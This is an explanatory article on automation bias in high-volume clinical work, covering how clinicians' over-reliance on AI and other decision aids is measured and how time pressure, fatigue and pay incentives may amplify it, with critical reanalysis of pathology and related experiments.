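# How time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives affect automation bias in high-volume clinical work

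## Automation bias and how its amplification is measured

A radiologist in a busy hospital has eighty chest scans to read. An AI system has already analysed all of them and marked suspicious spots with a box. The system is usually right, but it has boxed a harmless shadow on the forty-third scan and missed a small tumour on the sixty-first. The care of those two patients depends on whether the radiologist still looks closely enough to disagree with the system.

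Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated tool's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Decision aids are automated tools, with or without AI, that give a clinician a finding, score, alert, recommendation or draft. They include software that warns prescribers about drug interactions, interprets heart tracings or recommends approving or denying an insurance claim. Clinicians who decide many cases a day often work in a hurry, while tired, or for pay that rises with volume. These pressures seem likely to make automation bias worse, but this is hard to test because they also cause mistakes when clinicians have no decision aid.

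### Terms that began in the cockpit

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots and their automated aids. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the radiologist reports a nodule where the system boxed a shadow. An omission error is missing a problem because the decision aid did not flag it, as the radiologist might on the sixty-first scan.

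Omission and commission error rates do not always rise and fall together. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, cites a 1997 aviation study with omission errors at 55% and no commission errors, and two other studies in which commission errors were more common. In a clear case of omission in radiology, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system missed cancers on mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

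Complacency, a related concept, means too little monitoring or checking of a decision aid that is usually right. It describes how a person monitors the aid, whereas automation bias shows in the person's decisions. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) observed that researchers had mostly treated the two separately, and linked complacency to situations where several tasks compete for attention.

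The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Clinicians sometimes reject correct advice too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of the gullet condition Barrett's oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. A remedy that only makes people distrust the machine could therefore lose as many correct diagnoses as it gains. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn that calling an error "over-reliance" involves guessing its cause, and that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong remedy. For example, a radiologist who misses a tumour that the system did not flag may have trusted the system too much, or may have missed it regardless of the system.

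### Four ways to measure it

The most direct measure is the negative consultation, in which a clinician records a correct answer, sees wrong advice, and changes to an incorrect one. Goddard regards this as the clearest sign of automation bias because a plain count of agreements with wrong advice would include doctors who were already wrong before they saw it. The measure can still overcount, since some people change a right answer without any advice, and a doctor who was wavering might have switched anyway. It also requires clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the advice, while in much ordinary work the AI result is on the screen from the start.

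Comparing error rates does not require a first answer. Clinicians judge some cases with wrong advice and comparable cases with no advice, and the difference between the two error rates measures the harm from the wrong advice. The baseline must be no advice, because a comparison with right advice, which some studies use, combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice.

For judgments on a numerical scale, researchers borrow the weight of advice from the psychology of advice-taking. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the formula in their experiment with pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue:

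weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight a person gives to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is their initial estimate, A is the advice and F is their final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees an AI figure of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points, for a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption of the advice. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners (GPs) who assessed cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way.

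The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice. It gives values below 0 when someone moves away from the advice and above 1 when someone moves past it, and some researchers clip those values. Rosbach and colleagues use a normalised version, |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|), which always lies between 0 and 1 but loses the direction of the change. If the pathologist responds to the advice of 40% by lowering the estimate from 20% to 10%, the original weight is −0.5, a clear rejection. The normalised score is 0.25, which could be mistaken for mild agreement. Neither version accounts for whether the advice was correct, so a higher weight under time pressure shows heavier reliance but shows harm only where the advice was wrong.

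Researchers can also measure verification, the checking of a decision aid's output against the image, record or reference source. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) tracked whether participants opened the relevant drug references while prescribing, and what percentage of the time they spent viewing them. Fewer participants opened the references when alerts were incorrect than when there were no alerts, and less viewing time was associated with more omission and commission errors. For images, researchers can use eye tracking. In the mammography study reported by AuntMinnie, readers looked more briefly at the cancers that the AI had missed. Viewing time is only a proxy for checking, because an expert may need only a glance to check an easy scan.

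### Out of how many?

Goddard's own experiment shows how much a rate can depend on the choice of denominator. Twenty-six British GPs each prescribed for 20 written cases, 520 in all, and a simulated decision aid then gave advice that was wrong in 156 of them. On 27 occasions, a GP changed a correct prescription to an incorrect one. That is 5.2% of all cases but 17.3% of the cases with wrong advice.

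The rate can also be calculated from only the cases where this error was possible, which are those where the GP first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice. The GPs' first answers were right about half the time (262 of 520), and the program chose at random which cases carried wrong advice. If the GPs were also right at first in about half of the 156 cases with wrong advice, the error was possible in about 79 cases, and the rate is roughly one in three.

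All three figures are legitimate. The first estimates how often the error will occur in a day's work, but it depends heavily on the quality of the aid. If the advice had been wrong in 3% of cases instead of 30%, the 5.2% would have dropped to about 0.5% even if the doctors had behaved the same way. The last comes closest to describing the behaviour itself. Published studies differ in which figure they report, often without saying so. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is 38 negative consultations out of all 560 aided estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study, 19.4% of residents' decisions about what to do next followed a wrong AI estimate, counting only cases the residents had categorised correctly. Because the two percentages have different denominators, they can't be compared to determine which group was more biased.

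### Amplification as a difference of differences

Pressure amplifies automation bias if it increases harm more when a decision aid gives wrong advice than when clinicians work without an aid.

| Error rate | No aid | Wrong advice | Harm from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Hurried | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Effect of hurry | 10 points | 15 points | 5 points |

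In the table, time pressure amplifies automation bias by 5 percentage points. When the aid gives wrong advice, time pressure raises the error rate by 15 points, from 30% to 45%. It also adds 10 points when there is no aid, so only the remaining 5 are amplification. The effect of wrong advice gives the same answer, because wrong advice adds 10 points without time pressure and 15 with it.

An experiment therefore needs all four conditions. If it leaves out hurried clinicians working without an aid, researchers cannot separate amplified automation bias from the errors that rushing ordinarily causes.

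Whether time pressure appears to amplify automation bias can also depend on the scale used. In the example, wrong advice multiplies the error rate by 1.5 both when clinicians are unhurried (20% to 30%) and when they are hurried (30% to 45%), so the ratios show no amplification. In percentage points, however, the increase is 10 for unhurried clinicians and 15 for hurried ones. Percentage points are more useful for counting harmed patients, since the 5-point difference means five extra errors in every hundred cases with wrong advice. A finding of "no interaction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scale the study used.

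Measuring amplification takes a large sample because the estimate combines the statistical noise of four error rates. With 100 independent decisions in each condition of the invented example, the standard error of the amplification is about 9 percentage points, nearly twice the 5-point effect. An experiment would need about 2,600 decisions per condition, more than 10,000 in total, to have the customary 80% chance of detecting that effect. Designs in which the same clinicians judge the same cases in every condition can use fewer. Even so, finding no amplification in a small study usually rules out only a large effect.

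### How large the bias is without added pressure

The figure that writers on automation bias in medicine repeat most often is a 26% increase in the risk of a wrong decision when the advice is wrong. It comes from *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) that kept 74 studies from 13,821 papers, many of them from aviation. The review pooled the four health care experiments that were similar enough to combine. Participants made the wrong decision 231 times out of 427 (54.1%) with wrong advice and 172 times out of 407 (42.3%) without it, a difference of about 12 percentage points. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44).

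That figure is now dated, since the four experiments are from 1995 to 2009. Three tested computer readings of heart tracings. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated and handwritten infusion orders, which are not really advice in the usual sense. The same review reported negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases, based on four other studies that had no control group. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the 26% to Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), but it was pooled in the earlier review. Lyell and Coiera found that the literature was fragmented and that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

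Reviews of AI systems report much larger numbers, which need careful interpretation. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 narrative review, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the starting figures of around 80% as accuracy under correct advice, so the drop overstates the harm relative to using no AI.

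The same problem seems to affect *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a research-day poster that pooled five studies into an odds ratio of 4.89. Its odds ratio for inexperienced readers, 15.57, is almost exactly what the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% produces, which suggests that it too compared performance under wrong advice with performance under correct advice. Odds ratios are also higher than risk ratios when errors are common. The totals behind the earlier risk ratio of 1.26 would give an odds ratio of about 1.6. Some of the difference between 1.6 and 4.89 may be real, but these data are not enough to tell how much.

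The broadest recent survey is *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review that covered 45 studies, by Vanderbilt University's count (2026). In the 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice, incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but the review gives no single estimate of the size of the effect. Results vary widely between studies. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, while a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists that it cites found low reliance on AI overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable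 people are for the result.

### What the early reviews knew about pressure

Both early reviews connect automation bias with pressure. Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time constraint among the influences on it. Lyell and Coiera found the bias in both single tasks and multitasking, and linked it to how hard the advice is to verify. They concluded that it appears to be associated with cognitive load, the demand a task places on attention and working memory. More recently, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites another review's statement that automation bias is particularly pronounced under time pressure.

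There was little direct evidence for the early statements. In a thesis containing a fuller version of the first review, Goddard writes only that higher workloads "are posited to increase reliance". On time pressure, the thesis's discussion of causes cites one paper, from 2001, which "suggested" that urgency could push people towards the aid. Another study unexpectedly found that people performed better on harder trials, apparently because they inspected the data more closely.

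Goddard planned to run the missing test of time pressure in the prescribing experiment. Half of the GPs would have roughly 20 to 30 seconds per decision, and the other half would have unlimited time. The calculations called for 72 participants, but after emails to 3,005 people and appeals through colleagues, only 26 finished, and Goddard dropped the time-pressure condition. The remaining comparison, between hard and medium cases, showed no significant difference in negative consultations, but with only 27 of them in total, it was very unlikely to detect one.

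## Why pressure should change how much clinicians check

Checking a decision aid takes time and attention, and clinicians under pressure have little of either to spare. This plausible idea was the basis for the time-pressure test that Goddard had to drop. Under pressure, clinicians' attention may drift away from a tool that is usually right, or they may decide that checking is no longer worth the time. They may also keep checking as carefully as before and neglect some other part of the job.

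### Attention and the reliable aid

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey built their point about competing tasks into a model that explains complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. In a reading room, for example, a radiologist has to interpret scans, dictate reports and answer the phone, and nobody else will do any of it. The AI has already searched for nodules, so repeating that search is the easiest task to drop. Because the AI is usually right, dropping it rarely causes harm, and the radiologist learns to see it as safe to skip. As the workload grows, more tasks compete for the radiologist's attention, so the radiologist checks the AI less.

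This learning can reinforce itself, because a person who checks less also finds fewer of the aid's mistakes. Suppose an aid is wrong in 2% of cases and a check catches 80% of those mistakes. A clinician who checks 50 cases has about a 45% chance of finding no mistakes. If the clinician checks only 10 of the 50, the chance rises to about 85%, and the aid seems more reliable than it is.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, likewise expected trust and automation bias to develop through feedback from experience with an aid. They found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance. Discovering one mistake might therefore greatly reduce a clinician's complacency, but only if the clinician hears about it, which may not happen if a missed tumour is found a year later at another hospital.

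Some of the best evidence that skipped checks lead to errors comes from simulator experiments. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier ones in which participants supervised a life-support system with help from an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants in one experiment and 75% in the other acted on it, which is a commission error. Most of them had not looked up all the readings that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail were more prone to skip this step. These results link commission errors to missing checks, but they don't show that pressure on a clinician causes either.

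People can also make mistakes after opening the right information. Manzey and colleagues' results suggest that some participants discounted readings that contradicted the aid, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. An eye tracker would record that second kind of lapse as a completed check. If tired clinicians mostly lapse in this way, studies that measure only viewing time will miss much of fatigue's effect.

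The attentional account fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A person can't easily follow an instruction to notice something while attending to something else. The account fits less well with Lyell and Coiera's finding that the bias also appears when people have only one task. Competition between tasks may make the bias worse, but it can't be the only cause.

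### What a check is worth

A different way to explain skipped checks is that people weigh the cost of checking against the benefit. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* describes a model by Boksem and Tops in which people constantly weigh the energy that a task costs against the value of its outcome. Applied to a decision aid, and simplified a great deal, the rule would be to check if

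p × d × L > c × t

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check catches the mistake. L is the loss from an error, measured in the ordinary working minutes it would be worth spending to prevent it. The check takes t minutes, and c is the value of each minute, with an ordinary minute valued at 1.

Suppose the advice is wrong in 2% of cases, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and preventing an error is worth 100 minutes of a clinician's time on a quiet day. The expected gain from a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 minutes, so on a quiet day it makes sense to spend up to 1.6 minutes on it. If a queue of waiting patients doubles the value of a minute, the limit falls to 0.8 minutes. If the clinician is also tired and catches only 50% of mistakes, it falls to 0.5 minutes. A one-minute check is therefore worth doing on a quiet day but not when patients are waiting,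 even though the advice is just as likely to be wrong.

Nobody does this calculation for each scan, but clinicians' habits might come to approximate its result if they gradually stop doing checks that seem to take more effort than they are worth.

The queue and the tiredness also affect measurement differently. A tired radiologist misses tumours with or without an aid, so much of the harm from a lower d would also appear in the no-aid condition and would not count as amplification. But a radiologist can skip checking the AI's advice only when there is advice, so the extra errors from skipped checks are closer to what an amplification study is meant to measure.

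Payment for volume raises c, because time spent checking is taken from the next paid case. A salary with no productivity target would leave c lower, at least until the queue grew. Fear of liability would normally raise L, since an error then harms the clinician as well as the patient. But it could also discourage checking, because a clinician who expects more blame for overruling the aid than for following it has a reason not to look too hard for disagreement.

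Case difficulty can change three of the terms. Suppose a hard case raises the chance of wrong advice from 2% to 6% but halves d from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected gain from checking is now 2.4 minutes, more than in the ordinary case, so a clinician should be willing to check for longer. But if the check now takes four minutes instead of one, it isn't worth making. Difficulty could therefore increase or reduce checking, depending on whether the expected gain still exceeds the time needed.

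Preliminary tests for an experiment on fatigue show how people respond to such trade-offs. In *Separating the effects of task load and task motivation*, Earle, Hockey and colleagues asked participants to find a faulty node in a network of 30. Participants could reason out which nodes might be faulty, which took effort, or click on nodes more or less at random. In the preliminary tests, they overused the easy strategies, which took about as long as careful reasoning. The researchers then made guessing less attractive by adding a three-second delay after each wrong choice, which raised L in the formula.

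### Sensible and harmful deference

If skipping a check can be reasonable, following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bad judgment. If an aid is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases and a hurried clinician working alone would be wrong in 15%, a clinician who simply follows the aid makes 50 errors, and one who ignores it makes 150. All 50 errors come from following wrong advice, so a study that counted only such errors would find a good deal of automation bias, even though patients would be better off than if the hurried clinician had no aid.

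Patients might be better off if the clinician had time to check the aid's advice. If checks caught 80% of the aid's 50 mistakes and did no other harm, they would prevent 40 errors and leave 10. But checking all 1,000 cases at two minutes each would take 2,000 minutes, or 50 minutes per error prevented. That is worth spending to prevent a missed cancer, but the time would probably do more good elsewhere if the error is an unnecessary reminder to repeat a routine blood test.

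Checking can also do harm, which the formula leaves out, because clinicians will sometimes reject correct advice. Suppose a tired clinician catches only half of the aid's 50 mistakes and wrongly overrules 3% of its 950 correct answers. Checking would then prevent 25 errors and create about 28, so this clinician would do slightly better by following the aid without checking.

Deference is harmful when a clinician skips a check that would have been worth the time. This can easily happen when the clinician relies on an aid's average accuracy. An aid that is wrong in 2% of all cases might be wrong in 20% of patients who have had chest surgery. With the earlier values for d and L, and a queue that doubles the value of a minute, a check on one of those patients is worth up to eight minutes, compared with 0.8 minutes at the average error rate. A clinician who goes by the average will therefore skip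 a two-minute check on the patients for whom the aid is least accurate.

Clinicians may also check too little when their interests differ from the patient's. A long queue is a real reason to value minutes highly, because other sick people are waiting. If minutes are valuable only because each extra case brings in more income, skipping the check may benefit the clinician but not be worth the risk to the patient. The same behaviour can be sensible in one clinic and harmful in another, and counting errors after wrong advice isn't enough to tell which. A study also needs total errors, the error rate without the aid, and some idea of which patients the aid fails.

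### Hockey's rival prediction

The psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model gives a reason to doubt that pressure necessarily reduces checking. The model describes how people manage effort under stress, high workload or fatigue. Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, describe it as a control system with two loops. Well-practised work runs in the lower loop and takes little effort. When an "effort monitor" detects that performance falls short of the person's goals, control may pass to the upper loop, where the person can either work harder and accept the strain, or lower the goal and accept worse performance.

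People have a limit on how much effort they will put in, but they can change it. According to Earle and colleagues, a person who reaches the limit may raise it if the goal still matters enough. They may keep or lower it if they no longer value the goal or feel increasingly tired.

When people do protect the main task, their other work suffers. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes these "latent decrements", such as narrowed attention that harms peripheral tasks and greater use of mental shortcuts in work outside the main task. A radiologist might keep checking every AI mark but answer calls late, write thinner reports, or overlook something at the edge of the scan that nobody had asked about. People might even check more when they know they are impaired, as sleep-deprived students did in one simulator experiment.

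The prediction depends on what the clinician regards as the main task. If it is getting the diagnosis right, checking the aid is part of that task, and the clinician should make an extra effort to keep checking under pressure. If it is clearing the list by six o'clock, checking is a side task and should be among the first things the clinician drops. An insurance reviewer with a daily quota may be in that position. This makes the model difficult to refute, because a researcher could explain either result afterwards by assuming whichever goal fits. A fair test would have to establish the clinicians' priorities before measuring how much they check.

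Protection may also not last. In their main experiment, Earle and colleagues had 28 participants run a simulated life-support system for 100 minutes while one, three or five of its automatic controllers failed. The researchers also told some participants that critical onboard experiments depended on stable conditions and that they should keep up a high level of effort. More failures and the extra motivation both increased reported effort, and fatigue rose more steeply with the number of failures among the motivated participants. Afterwards, this group also used more low-effort strategies on the fault-finding task.

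The experiment measured effort and fatigue, not reliance on advice, so applying its results to automation bias is an inference. If the pattern carries over, a conscientious clinician might check thoroughly all morning, then check less thoroughly in the afternoon because of fatigue. A short experiment would find no effect of pressure because it would end before the decline.

Descriptions of the model differ on why protection fails. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* presents effort as a limited resource that prolonged or intense stress may deplete. Earle and colleagues report Hockey's later conclusion that fatigue is better understood as a motivational mechanism that steers people away from unrewarding activities. These explanations imply different remedies. If the resource has run out, warnings and incentives at the end of a shift will do little, and only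 rest or a lighter list will help. If motivation is the problem, a strong enough reason to check could restore checking for a while, but with more fatigue later.

Control over one's own schedule may matter too. Hockey and Earle (2006), in *Control over the scheduling of simulated office work*, compared people who chose the order of their tasks with people who followed a fixed schedule. Workload had less effect on fatigue, and on most secondary tasks, when people could choose. The study did not measure reliance on a decision aid either, but it suggests that a clinician who can put off a difficult case until after a break may be under less strain than one with an equally long list who cannot.

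### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

All three accounts are consistent with a clinician checking less at the end of a bad day, so that observation alone does little to distinguish them. Their predictions differ more when an experiment changes one condition at a time. The table lists the predictions of each account in its simplest form, and its last column assumes that clinicians treat checking as part of the main task.

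| Change | Competition for attention | Costs and benefits | Compensatory control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second task, with no deadline | Checking falls | Little change | Checking holds and the second task suffers |
| Shorten the time, with no second task | Little change | Checking falls, slowest checks first | Checking holds at first, with more effort |
| Raise the cost of an error | Little change | Checking rises | Checking rises, followed by more fatigue |

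Comparing quick and slow checks would be another useful test. If clinicians weigh the time and effort of a check against its benefit, hurry should hardly change how often they do a two-second check but should sharply reduce how often they do a two-minute one. Manzey and colleagues similarly predicted that complacency in their simulator would depend on the effort needed for verification. A clinician whose attention is elsewhere, however, could miss even the two-second check.

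Experience with the aid should also affect how much clinicians check. A clinician who weighs the benefit of checking against the time it takes, and who knows that the aid often fails in patients who have had surgery, should keep checking its output for those patients when rushed and check less for others. If checking falls equally for both groups, the cause is more likely to be lost attention or a general habit of trust than a deliberate trade-off.

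To test for compensatory control, researchers need to record diagnostic accuracy, checking, performance on secondary tasks and reported effort in the same clinicians, for long enough to catch a late decline. If accuracy stays the same under pressure while effort rises and other work gets worse, the clinicians are keeping their decisions accurate by working harder and giving less attention to other tasks. If accuracy, effort and other work all stay the same, the pressure was probably too mild for a useful test.

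## Time pressure

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) later ran a version of the time-pressure test that Goddard had to drop. For *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, they asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate tumour cell percentages with and without AI, and with and without a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues published a longer analysis of the same data in 2026. Under the countdown, participants relied slightly more on the AI but did not abandon correct answers more often. Laboratory experiments on time pressure and automation have produced conflicting results, largely because they measured different things and showed people the advice at different moments.

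### Ten seconds per image

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), each participant estimated 20 images unaided, then repeated the same 20 two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown, shown as a bar at the top of the screen that ran down and changed colour. After three-quarters of the time, the image and the AI's output blurred, but the software still accepted late answers. The researchers had calculated that entering an estimate would take about seven seconds. People in a pilot found that too short, so the researchers set the limit at ten, the average time of the pilot's fastest participant.

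The AI, a working cell detector, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. One common DNA test needs samples with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. Participants switched to the AI's side of 25% in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 were negative consultations, in which a correct answer became wrong. Negative consultations occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 of the 280 made without it.

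The equal rates do not rule out an effect of the countdown. If the estimates were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 4 percentage points lower under the countdown to 4 points higher. The rate without the countdown was 6.8%, so the true rate with it could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, and the researchers did not repeat the images without it to measure how often estimates change anyway.

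### Whether the errors grew

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. In the negative consultations, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. They did not test this difference for significance because the small subset of cases did not reliably meet the assumptions of their tests.

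The standard deviations (17.4 and 20.7) allow a rough check. If the 38 cases were independent, the 8.4-point difference would have a standard error of about 6.2 and a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 21. A difference at least this large would then occur about one time in five even if the countdown had no effect.

Participants' reliance on the wrong advice rose too little under the countdown to explain the increase in errors, although the researchers suggest it as the cause. In the negative consultations, the average weight of advice was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If a pathologist's own estimate is accurate and the AI is off by 40 points, that rise moves the final estimate only 2.8 points further from the truth. For the same rise to add 8.4 points, the AI would have to be off by about 120 points, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100. If the increase is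 real, most of it must have another cause, possibly harder images or worse advice in the 19 cases under the countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues also argue that the 8.4-point increase was larger than time pressure alone would produce, because the countdown raised the average error by only 1.7 points (from 13.6 to 15.3) when participants worked without AI. But that average covers every image, including the easy ones, whereas the 8.4-point figure covers only estimates that had already gone wrong. A fairer baseline would be how much the countdown increased the error in unaided estimates that fell on the wrong side of 25%.

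Across all the images, the countdown added 1.7 points of error without AI but only 0.5 points with it (from 11.7 to 12.2), which is the opposite of amplification. This interaction was far from significant (p = 0.46), and even the evidence for the unaided effect was weak, since its p-value of 0.045 comes from a one-tailed test and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The averages also combine right and wrong advice, so help on some images could hide amplified harm on others. Rosbach and colleagues split their results by time pressure and by advice quality, but not by both together.

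### More weight on the advice

The countdown most clearly affected the weight of advice, which rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical models, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants therefore still gave their own judgment slightly more weight than the AI's under the countdown.

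Some of this rise could be noise. Participants had the countdown for the same images in both rounds, so both estimates of those images were hurried, and hurried estimates vary more. The normalised formula counts any change between rounds as a response to the advice. If a pathologist ignores an AI figure of 50% but their estimate drifts from 30% to 25% between rounds, their score is 0.17. If hurry doubles the drift, so that the second estimate is 20%, the score rises to 0.25, even though they still ignore the AI. The statistical models have a similar weakness, because a noisier first estimate predicts the final one less well and leaves more variation that the AI's figure could account for.

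If the extra reliance was real, it may have done no harm. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 in the final estimate when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Relying more on the AI's better advice would have helped patients, and this could explain why time pressure harmed performance less when participants had AI.

In the companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, which seems to conflict with the result above. Confirmation bias here means the tendency to accept wrong advice because it agrees with one's own mistake. The researchers studied cases in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate all erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the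 AI's. The slope of this relationship was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it.

This is probably the same finding in another form. If someone moves a share *w* of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, 1 − *w* of the gap remains. A slope of 0.65 therefore means that participants closed about 35% of the gap, and a slope of 0.56 means about 44%. Heavier reliance on all advice, whether or not it agreed with participants, would produce this change.

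The researchers knew that the slope alone could not establish confirmation bias, so they ran a second analysis. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.60 when it was wrong but within 15 points of the participant's mistaken first estimate, and 0.43 when it was further away. This analysis is better evidence of confirmation bias, but they did not run it separately with and without the countdown. The difference between the two slopes is also only about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to rule out chance.

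### When more reliance helps

In a study outside medicine, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

Both results follow from people handing decisions to the aid. Suppose a hurried person working alone is right 75% of the time. Handing decisions to an aid that is right 95% of the time raises accuracy on those decisions by 20 percentage points on average, while using an aid that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 15. An experimenter can therefore make time pressure look helpful or harmful by choosing a more or less accurate aid.

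Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe the earlier results in more detail. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, but under time pressure they followed its advice and matched or beat it. Time pressure had corrected a habit of rejecting good advice. The examiners who disregarded correct AI suggestions about Barrett's oesophagus showed the same habit. Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search and found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find, which makes sense because people need less help with targets they can spot quickly.

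Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a task closer to radiology. Participants looked for letters hidden in a simulated medical image, and the researchers tracked their search by mouse movements. Time pressure made people worse at telling images with a target from those without one when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. Both time pressure and the aid reduced how much they searched. People with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

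Someone who simply followed the aid would have matched its accuracy, so the participants must sometimes have overruled it when it was right. Searching less and agreeing with the aid more are therefore separate effects, and measuring one does not show whether the other occurred. A hurried radiologist could check the AI's marks less carefully and still reject a correct one on a hunch.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether showing people more of how an automated aid works would reduce the effects of time pressure. People had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject the aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and felt a higher workload. Greater transparency improved their accuracy but did not eliminate the drop caused by time pressure. That drop might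 come from accepting more wrong advice, rejecting more right advice, or both, so it is not necessarily automation bias.

### What people see first

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see the AI's output before or after giving their own answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments by other researchers, both with people who were not experts in the task. Rastogi and colleagues showed an AI prediction at the start, and people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. Cao and colleagues showed AI advice after people had answered, and people were more willing to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the answer they started with, whether it was the AI's or their own. Time pressure should therefore increase reliance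 on the AI when its output comes first and reduce it when the person answers first.

The pathology experiment fits this pattern, even though the participants made their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They had made those estimates two weeks earlier, and in the second round the AI's estimate appeared on the screen with the image. The AI's estimate therefore in effect came first, and participants gave it more weight under the countdown.

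Rosbach and colleagues cite two luggage-screening experiments as evidence that people rely less on aids when time is short, but the results are hard to reconcile with that claim. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the advice came before their own inspection, the shorter time harmed performance with or without an aid, but when it came afterwards, the shorter time harmed only those without one. Advice given after inspection therefore compensated for the shorter time, although Cao and colleagues' result might suggest that hurried people would ignore it.

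The results may differ because the experimenters shortened different steps. The luggage experiments limited inspection time, which may leave a person with an unreliable first answer and good reason to take advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cao and colleagues found people usually relied less on the AI when they had less time to reconsider, but that cutting the time for the first look had no consistent effect.

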